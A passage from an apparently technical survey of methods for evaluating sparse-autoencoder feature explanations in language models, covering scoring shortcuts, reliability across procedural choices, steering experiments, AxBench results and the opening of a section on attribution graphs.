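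It is also unclear whether the language models took these shortcuts. For each of three models, Chen found 16 passages where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages and rejected all 5 inactive ones, so they rarely followed the rule, but 16 passages are too few to be conclusive. The number of marks may have influenced the models' answers. They tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule also did well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, though this could simply reflect how sharply those features respond.

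Even if the models never used the shortcuts, a balanced accuracy of 0.838 on these items is hard to interpret, because a rule without access to the description can do better. It is better to compare the score with the same scorer's result when given a wrong description. Chen ran this control with simulation on ordinary web text, using 49 of the features. Each test window had 64 tokens, with the peak at a random position, and half the windows came from random text. A rule based on the best fixed position, which Chen chose after seeing the results, scored only 0.015.

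The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one, taken from another feature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Shuffling leaves the test passages and the scorer unchanged, so the difference must come from the match between explanation and feature. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about when these features are active, although 0.331 is a modest correlation.

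Jev gave higher scores on Neuronpedia's passages than on ordinary text for 44 of the 49 features, with averages of 0.478 and 0.331. The two sets also differed in length and in their share of inactive passages, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had reordered them. When Chen applied this test to artificial rankings, it detected distortion only once the shortcut's weight reached 0.6, so it could miss a milder distortion.

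The problem is wider than one website's windows, though it takes different forms:

- In a small set of Gemma features on Neuronpedia, the peak could be anywhere in the window and the ninth-token trick had no counterpart, but counting marks scored 0.981 against 0.794 for the language models.
- Delphi's default settings always mark the same position in inactive passages, which allows a simple rule to reach 0.978.
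- OpenAI's public simulation data list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity on those five and nowhere else scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160.

GPT-4 could not have used that order because it never saw it. The last result still shows that a simulator can score by recognising which passages are active, even if it cannot locate the activity within them. Chen separates these two parts of the score, and on ordinary text 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from locating activity within passages.

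### Reliability and validity

A score can also change because of researchers' arbitrary choices. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using up to about 270 features per experiment from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the body of text, the random sample of passages that activate the feature, the model that wrote the explanation, or the explanation's wording.

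The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity comes from FADE, a framework by Puri and colleagues (2025). A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and purity is high if ranking the passages by the feature's activation puts those with the concept above those without it.

Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

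$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score. Van der Ben and colleagues regard values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or above as good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when features have no lasting differences. The first number in each table cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

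| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

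Except for fuzzing, the scores were fairly robust to rewording, but they changed a lot when new passages were drawn from the same text. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to almost identical explanations, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. With simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as little as random selections would. Anyone who picks a few high-scoring features for closer study could easily have ended up with different ones from another draw.

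Some of the variation in scores between bodies of text may be genuine, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text, where specialised features are a less likely explanation.

The simulation results may exaggerate the instability of the original method. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for each token, but the prompt printed in its appendix is for one number per passage, and a correlation over a few passages is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens. The average simulation score on Pythia also moved from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that average scores are mostly stable. The detection results do not have this problem, but their reliability across draws was also poor. This may be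 partly because the features had similar detection scores, which lowers the ICC.

Researchers often use explanation scores to decide which type of dictionary is better. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and found that the type explained less of the variation in scores than choices in the scoring procedure did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of dictionary for less than 7% according to the paper's main text, or 50% and 2% according to its appendix. The type mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% or 15%, but the body of text accounted for 50% or 46%. A difference between two dictionaries on a single draw from a single body of text is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The study covers only three types of dictionary, one layer per model and one scorer, so these shares may not carry over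 to other settings.

A score is reliable if it stays the same when it should, and valid if it measures what researchers take it to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only reliability, which limits validity. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. For detection on Pythia, a reliability of 0.18 across draws implies a limit of about 0.42 for a score from a single draw. A perfectly reliable score could still be invalid as evidence of use, as with the merged feature in the toy network.

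The available comparisons do not show that a scorer favours descriptions by a model from its own family, as it might if, for instance, both models use words in similar ways. Van der Ben and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash to score its own descriptions and those by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On Pythia, Gemini Flash's descriptions averaged 0.643 for detection and 0.740 for simulation, while GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.637 and 0.753. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B.

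These results are evidence against a large effect but do not rule out a smaller one. With a single scorer, a bias towards its own family could cancel out a real difference in quality between the writers. Van der Ben and colleagues also state in one passage of the appendix that the scorer was a different model from both writers, in which case it would share a family with neither. A direct test would use one writer and one scorer from each of two families, with each scorer rating both writers' explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues raise a related concern about their rewording test. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the new wordings, so the scores may look more robust to rewording than they are.

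### Testing explanations against the network's output

Shuffled explanations and better test passages make a score a more trustworthy measure of how well a description predicts activation, but evidence about influence on the network's output requires a different test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposes two tests of an explanation. In the observational test, an explanation means that the neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. In the intervention test, it means that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, so the concept affects the network's output through this neuron.

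"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" applied observational and causal tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The observational failures matter as much as the causal ones, because they mean that some high-scoring explanations were wrong even about when the neurons were active. Error rates may differ for dictionary features, but describing when a feature is active still doesn't establish what effect it has.

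Another approach is to base the description on the output from the start. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words to do with reputation. No simple description of the input fitted it, and its detection score was only 0.6. They call such units output features. To score them, they generate text with and without a change to the feature, and then measure how much more probable the description becomes for a scorer that has read the changed text:

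$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{changed text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A strong enough change can make a model repeat one theme endlessly, which is easy to describe but uninformative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only changes that alter the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Descriptions of real features scored higher than randomly assigned descriptions and descriptions of features from a random dictionary. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a feature that is hard to describe by its inputs may be easy to describe by its effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025) also describes features by their effects.

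For output-based descriptions, the correct answers come from text the network generates rather than from the encoder. But changing a feature's activation is a form of steering, so the score supports the claim that the feature can influence the network's output, not that the network uses the feature.

### Changing who supplies the labels

FADE's purity score reverses the roles in detection, where the language model tries to predict labels set by the encoder. For purity, the language model labels the passages by reading them, and the score measures how well the feature's activation ranks the relevant passages above the others. Suppose four passages, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, are about deception, cooking, deception and football. For the description "deception", the precision is 1 at the first relevant passage and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. The encoder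 no longer determines the correct answers, although the description still comes from examples that it selected. Purity also has low reliability across draws, so a single result is limited evidence.

Others avoid written descriptions altogether, as Paulo and Belrose do in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (2026). This removes the explainer's errors and any effect of its wording. But any judgement of whether a feature's active passages belong together still depends on the encoder, because the encoder determines which passages count as active.

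Zhang and Wang are concerned with a later step, in which researchers average the scores of single features to rate a whole dictionary. They propose that a good dictionary should meet five conditions:

- Each feature stands for one concept.
- No two features stand for the same concept.
- Every concept that matters has a feature.
- No feature is permanently inactive.
- Only a few features are active on any input.

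They object to simple averages because a few features account for much of the activity. Their measure of this is dominance, the share of the total activation on an input *x* that comes from feature *i*:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Across hundreds of dictionaries, the ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries for more than 30%. Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant features were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An unweighted average can hide the low scores of these features. If 10 features out of 1,000 score 0.3 and the rest score 0.8, the unweighted average is 0.795. If those ten features account for 30% of the activation, the average weighted by dominance is 0.65.

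The weighted average is a better guide to how much of a typical reconstruction people can understand. But the encoder still provides the correct answers for each feature's score, and now also the weights. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but their measure cannot establish this contribution. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more carefully that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the features.

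## Steering along a feature's own decoder direction

Steering comes closer than an explanation score to showing what later layers do with a feature, because the researcher observes the original network's output. But the steering direction comes from the decoder, while the label being tested usually comes from passages selected using the encoder.

### Adding and clamping

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector:

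$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, scale the step *s* to the feature's range, for example by multiplying the feature's maximum activation by a chosen factor.

The alternative is to clamp the feature, which means setting its activation to a fixed value *a* whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the procedure of Templeton and colleagues. They encode the vector, replace $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ with *a*, decode the result and add back the error term. The other features' contributions stay the same, which leaves

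$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping a feature to *a* therefore adds a multiple of its decoder direction that varies from token to token. If *a* is 10, the multiple is 7 on a token where the feature's activation is 3, and 10 on a token where the feature is inactive. Setting *a* to 0 removes the feature's contribution, which researchers call ablation.

Some experiments leave out the error term. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a formula for its interventions in which the network receives only the altered reconstruction. This pushes the activation along $\mathbf{d}_i$ and also removes whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The right baseline is then the unsteered reconstruction, because the untouched network differs from the steered one in both ways.

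Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers. Templeton and colleagues report them as multiples of a feature's maximum activation, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw values between 100 and 575.

### Why many directions pass

Suppose *y* is one of the network's outputs, such as the logit of the word "coffee", the number from which the network computes that word's probability. The gradient **g** of *y* at **x** is the direction in which *y* rises fastest. For a small step,

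$$y(\mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}) \approx y(\mathbf{x}) + s\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g})$$

The effect of steering on *y* is the step size multiplied by the inner product of the decoder direction with the gradient of *y*. Half of all directions have a positive inner product with this gradient, and steering along any of them raises *y*.

Requiring a large effect excludes more directions than requiring a particular sign, but it does little to rule out a direction blended with others that don't affect the output. Activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so a unit vector at 80 degrees to the gradient would typically have about 11 times the effect of a random one, even though 97% of its squared length lies in directions with no first-order effect on *y*.

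Any vector perpendicular to **g** can be added to the decoder direction without changing the first-order effect, and these vectors fill a 4,095-dimensional space. Measuring more outputs narrows the choice because each output has its own gradient, but ten outputs with independent gradients would still leave 4,086 dimensions of alternatives. Varying the prompts also helps, since the gradient changes with the input. Successful steering thus shows that a direction is sufficient to affect the measured outputs. To conclude that the direction is a variable the network uses, a researcher needs a reason to prefer it to the many others that would have had the same effect.

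*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives some evidence that such alternatives exist inside real dictionaries. The paper compares features with a probing direction, which comes from a classifier for the target behaviour. Features close to that direction tended to steer about equally well, so successful steering does not single out one feature.

In a common pair of demonstrations, raising a feature produces more of a concept and lowering it produces less. Under the formula, changing the sign of *s* reverses the effect of a small step, so the second result adds little to the first.

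Ablation is closer to a test of use, because it starts from an activation that occurred naturally. Its first-order effect on the output is $-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})$, so it depends on the decoder as well as on how active the feature is. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) highlights a footnote in which Templeton and colleagues report that a first-order estimate of this kind correlated much better with the measured effects of ablation than the features' activations did. Removing a strongly active feature may therefore have little effect on the output.

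Ablation doesn't expose the merged feature in the toy network, at least on typical inputs. When A and B are both present, removing the feature subtracts 1 from each number, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The same happens in the averaging network, which uses the merged variable. The two networks differ on an input with B alone, where ablation takes the output from 0 to −0.5 in the toy network and from 0.5 to 0 in the averaging network.

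The first-order formula can fail for large steps, which are common in steering. Pushing a feature several times beyond its natural maximum can produce activation vectors unlike those that any text produces, and the network may process them differently from normal ones. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend steering with sparse autoencoders, call it "controlled damage" to the model.

### Labels from the encoder, effects from the decoder

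Training links a feature's encoder and decoder directions only through reconstruction, so a correct description of the text that activates the feature may not describe the feature's effect on the output.

Arad and colleagues measured the gap with the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's final output step directly to an intermediate vector. Applied to a decoder direction, it gives the tokens that the direction would promote if no further layers intervened. They took the top 20 tokens for each feature as its list $\ell$, and then calculated two scores. The input score takes *T*, the set of tokens on which the feature is most active across up to 100 passages, and gives the share that appears in the list:

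$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature with a large factor. They then found the highest-ranked token from the list in the model's predictions, with rank *r* and probability *p*:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is high when steering makes a listed token very probable.

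They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low in the layers in between. Few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Moderate steering did not make the model write "primary", and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature in layer 22, which had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Even features with high scores on both measures often promoted related words instead of their top token. When Arad and colleagues steered with a feature whose top token was "contact",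 "lenses" kept appearing in the text.

These examples also show that a true claim can fail a steering test. The network may well use the layer 8 feature to register that the last word was "primary", and "school" is a sensible next word. But a judge who looked for "primary" would mark the feature as a failure. For claims about use, this lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio, so a failure is also weaker evidence against the claim than it seems.

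Selecting features by output score improved steering. With all features included, the steered texts contained about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. After Arad and colleagues removed every feature with an output score below 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference, so the gain did not come from having fewer features.

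However, the decoder direction supplies almost everything in this part of the experiment: the steering vector, the list of target tokens for the output score, and the tokens that count as success in the generated text. Near the final layer, even a random vector would raise the tokens at the top of its own list if it were added with enough strength, because the list comes from applying the output step to that same vector. Arad and colleagues' comparison with random subsets does not address this, because the subsets still consist of dictionary features. A high output score helps identify which features will work for steering, but it does not test a label that comes from the encoder.

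Wang and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with better explanation scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders, using five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They scored each dictionary's explanations using a form of detection on held-out passages. They then steered with 100 of the dictionary's features, and another language-model judge rated the text for the target concept, fluency and following the instruction.

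Kendall's tau between the ranking of dictionaries by explanation quality and the ranking by steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the number of pairs of dictionaries that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there were no ties, the dictionary with the better explanations would also be better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

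The link was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries, with about 50 active features per token, where tau was 0.54. For dictionaries with about 520 active features, tau was −0.22, but that group had only 15 dictionaries, so the result is compatible with no relation. These figures compare averages for whole dictionaries, so they don't show how well one feature's explanation score predicts its own effect.

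Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They report steering scores 52.52% higher on average than when selecting features by output score. As part of the method, they divide the features into tiers, steer with each tier and keep the best one for each dictionary. Choosing the best tier would inflate the gain unless they measured it on prompts not used for that choice.

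After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. The paper's abstract describes this as a correlation between interpretability and steering performance, but its method overview describes a correlation between interpretability and the *improvement* from selection. A dictionary could start with good steering scores and improve little, so a zero correlation with improvement would not show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

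### Judging steered text

In most of these experiments, a language model is given the target concept and then rates the steered text. A judge asked whether a paragraph about breakfast incorporates "coffee" may accept a mention of a hot drink, but it might also have accepted "breakfast", "hospitality" or "morning routines". Judges can also be too strict. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that clearly matched the label but got a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of steered texts more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the model favoured particular steering methods.

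Blind judging keeps the label from influencing the judge's description. The judge reads steered and unsteered texts in random order, without seeing the label, and describes how they differ. A second judge can then match that description to one of several labels. Guessing among ten labels would succeed 10% of the time, which gives a direct estimate of how often a false label passes. The wrong labels should include some that are close in meaning to the proposed one. A direction that promotes hot drinks in general would easily pass as "coffee" if the alternatives were "football" and "tax law", but it would often fail if one of them were "tea".

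Other comparisons separate the effect of this particular direction from the effects of any intervention:

| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Several unsteered texts for each prompt | The model sometimes writes this anyway |
| A random direction, with a push of the same size | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| An unrelated feature from the same dictionary | Any dictionary direction has the effect |
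| A feature with a similar label | The effect belongs to a broader topic than the label |
| The same text with a different label for the judge | The judge finds whatever the label names |

Equal steps along two directions can disturb a network by very different amounts, so a better comparison also matches the total change in next-token probabilities, as Paulo and colleagues did for their output-based descriptions. Steering along the directions of a random dictionary is a separate control, which tests the method of building dictionaries rather than one feature's label.

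The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows why several unsteered texts are needed. Durmus and colleagues gave Claude the opening "I asked the nurse a question, and" and steered a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". At a steering factor of 0, Claude's completions included both "she answered kindly" and "he took the time to explain thoroughly". A single steered completion with either pronoun would therefore be uninformative, and only a change in how often each pronoun occurs could count as an effect.

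A steering test also needs to measure off-target effects, which are changes that the label does not predict. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features that mediate a model's refusal of unsafe requests. The model became more robust to jailbreak attempts, but its general capabilities suffered. If they had measured only safety, the steering would have looked like precise control of refusal.

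Off-target measures can also make a weak intervention look good. According to Ronge and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues' main study tested 29 features on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning and found little loss of ability for steering factors between −5 and 5. Ronge and colleagues object that steering a feature with hardly any influence would also leave the exam score unchanged. A small loss of ability is therefore informative only when the steering also has a measured effect on its target.

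### From the Golden Gate Bridge to coffee

The best-known steering demonstration used the Golden Gate Bridge feature from Templeton and colleagues' paper, which had set out to establish the specificity and influence of this feature and a few others. In May 2024, Anthropic publicly demonstrated Claude 3 Sonnet with the feature turned up. Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

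This is strong evidence that the feature influences the output, because a random direction would have some effect but would be very unlikely to turn conversations towards one particular bridge. It is weaker evidence that the feature's label is correct. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a contemporary critique, praises the demonstration but raises the concern that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text on which this feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. Steering at high strength does not address that concern, because it tests only the feature's effect on the output.

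When Templeton and colleagues clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation and asked for the best way to the grocery store, Claude changed its answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". A judge who counted mentions of bridges could confuse this feature with one for a specific bridge in San Francisco, which is why comparisons between similar features matter. Counting mentions of San Francisco would separate the two better.

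Ronge and colleagues repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available dictionaries with labels written by a language model. Each of Llama's 32 layers had its own dictionary of about 32,000 features. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude, so they tested the general method and not Templeton and colleagues' specific features.

The basic effect was easy to reproduce. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. When steered at strength 2 with a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", it continued with coffee. Negative steering removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast and a crop from Brazil. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including one for regret and sadness and another for phrases like "would have". The coffee feature was active on coffee-related text in English, German and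 Japanese.

The effects were less reliable when Ronge and colleagues varied the strength, layer or context:

- With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model changed its favourite sport from baseball to soccer. It named tennis only at strength 2.
- A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, but at 6 and 8 the model first named hot tea. At 8 its grammar also began to break down.
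- A feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10, and never to a pigeon.
- Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers tended to have little effect.

The last observation seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues, who found the most effective features in later layers. This may be partly because the two teams set the steering strength differently. Ronge and colleagues multiplied the decoder direction by a chosen coefficient. They noticed that coffee features had larger activations in deeper layers, so the same coefficient would be a smaller push relative to typical activations there. Arad and colleagues scaled their steps to the largest feature activation on the prompt. They also counted single tokens from the decoder's own list, whereas Ronge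 and colleagues looked for a change of subject.

A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coffee shop", but also on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it in a sentence about a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words like "casket". The activations and the steering were consistent with each other but not with the label, and "words that begin with 'coff'" would be a better description. The funeral sentence could distinguish between the two descriptions. The usual prompt about a favourite drink might never have revealed the error, because a feature matching either description would most likely lead to "coffee" there.

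A feature labelled for hazards and influential experiences was also active on photographic exposure. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but differed in their activations and effects. Five features in layer 18 had labels related to coffee, and Ronge and colleagues could not distinguish them by testing each on ten terms chosen to fit its label. Steering one of these features to produce talk of coffee is weak evidence for its particular label if steering the others would do the same.

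Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these are examples, which do not show what fraction of features misbehave. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety, and this is a reasonable objection to relying on labels. Some of the failures may also be due to chance. The model samples its words partly at random, and a slight disturbance can change the outcome, so the switch from baseball to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis. Repeated samples with random directions of equal size would settle that.

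### AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, replaced selected examples with scores over hundreds of concepts. Its main set has 500 concepts for each of two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Each concept is paired with a dictionary feature whose Neuronpedia description matches it.

A method has to make the model incorporate the concept while it responds to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem. A language-model judge then gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept (*C*), the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The score for a text is their harmonic mean:

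$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. Repeating the target word endlessly therefore scores zero. The instruction and fluency ratings act as measures of off-target effects, but only within the same text, and the judge is still given the concept.

The table gives AxBench's scores for several methods, followed by Arad and colleagues' results on the same concepts. LoRA trains a small number of extra weights. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn to edit activations, and DiffMean adds the difference between the average activations on text with and without the concept. All four need examples of each concept.

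| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original results, the sparse autoencoder did worse than even DiffMean, which only subtracts one average from another. Prompting did far better than every other method. It benefits from the developers having trained the model to follow instructions, but the other baselines don't have that advantage.

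The low scores have at least two explanations. The features' directions may have little useful effect, or the labels may correctly describe the text that activates the features but wrongly describe how steering changes the output. Neuronpedia's labels come mainly from text on which the features are active, so AxBench tests the decoder against a description of the encoder's behaviour. It is therefore a demanding test of whether the labels can be trusted for steering, but a less fair test of whether the directions have any interpretable effects.

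Arad and colleagues argue that better feature selection closes most of the gap, and describe the improvement as nearly threefold. That figure compares their best results with AxBench's. Compared with their own results for all features, the improvement is about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The rest of the gain was present before they filtered any features, and they suggest that it may come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. At layer 31, a repeat of the same method scored more than twice as high as the original, so the benchmark is a poor basis for fine comparisons.

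They also report that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That figure uses LoRA as the comparison, and it would be 87% against ReFT-r1, which scored higher at that layer. A more serious problem is that the filtered average covers only the features that passed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. The higher average is therefore irrelevant to someone who needs to steer towards a concept whose feature failed the filter.

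### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels as well as the selection. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their own questions. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the tag applied if this share exceeded a threshold. They then compared these predictions with the users' tags:

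$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of correct predictions of a tag, *FP* is the number of predictions on posts without the tag, and *FN* is the number of posts with the tag that the feature missed. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, the weight *w* is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. The score therefore favours features that are rarely active on anything but the tagged subject.

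They ignored tags attached to very few posts, removed features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. They tested the pairs with AxBench's scoring on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Because they developed the method on layer 32 and some of the forums, layer 17 and the remaining forums are a fairer test.

On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's reference value for LoRA, though still below prompting. On the concept rating alone, most of the gap to prompting disappeared. The paper's title states that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but the results are closer to the partial rebuttal described in the abstract. The LoRA value comes from AxBench's concepts and layers, whereas the new features are the best matches for common tags. Simple labels like "baseball" are also easier to steer towards than many of Neuronpedia's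 descriptions, and prompting improved with the new labels too. A direct comparison would require training LoRA on the same tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best strength separately for each feature and tested it on held-out prompts. They present this as a departure from AxBench, which they believe used one strength for all features. But Wang and colleagues say that AxBench chose a strength for each concept, so choosing strengths separately may explain less of the improvement than it seems to.

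The improvement depends on labels from outside the dictionary. Stack Exchange users tagged the posts without knowing about the features, so they cannot have fitted the tags to a feature's strongest examples. The label can therefore fail independently on posts where the tags disagree with the encoder and in generated text where the decoder has the wrong effect. The direction still comes from the dictionary, and many similar directions could produce text about baseball, so Jørgensen and Hansen overstate the case when they suggest that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label.

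Their most informative result is that leaving out the output score had only a modest effect on performance. Without it, they selected features only by how well each feature's activations matched the tags, and the features still tended to have the corresponding effect on the output. The selected features also did better than random ones when both used the original Neuronpedia labels, so the simpler tags cannot explain the whole improvement. For features that closely match a common subject, the input label is apparently a better guide to the output than Arad and colleagues' random sample suggests.

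The same tagged posts could also supply a competing direction, such as the difference between the average activations on posts with and without "baseball". If the dictionary's direction steered better with the same loss of fluency, that would be evidence that it captures something beyond what the labels alone provide. If the two did equally well, the result would give no reason to regard the dictionary's direction as the network's own.

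## Attribution graphs tested in the replacement model and in the original network

A steering experiment tests one direction at a time. An attribution graph is a broader hypothesis that a network reached its answer to one prompt through a particular series of steps, each represented by features. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the graph in a copy of the network that contains the dictionary, so almost any dictionary would produce a graph that agrees with the copy. Only a test in the original network can show whether that network takes the same steps, and such tests differ in how much of the dictionary they reuse.

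### From a cross-layer transcoder to a replacement model

In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore includes contributions from features in all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell}\;\sum_i a_i^{\ell'}\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell}$$

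Here $a_i^{\ell'}$ is the activation of feature *i* in layer $\ell'$, and $\mathbf{d}_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell}$ is the vector it adds at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

In the penalty, $\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}\|$ is the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, no matter how many layers it writes to.

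They trained such dictionaries for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

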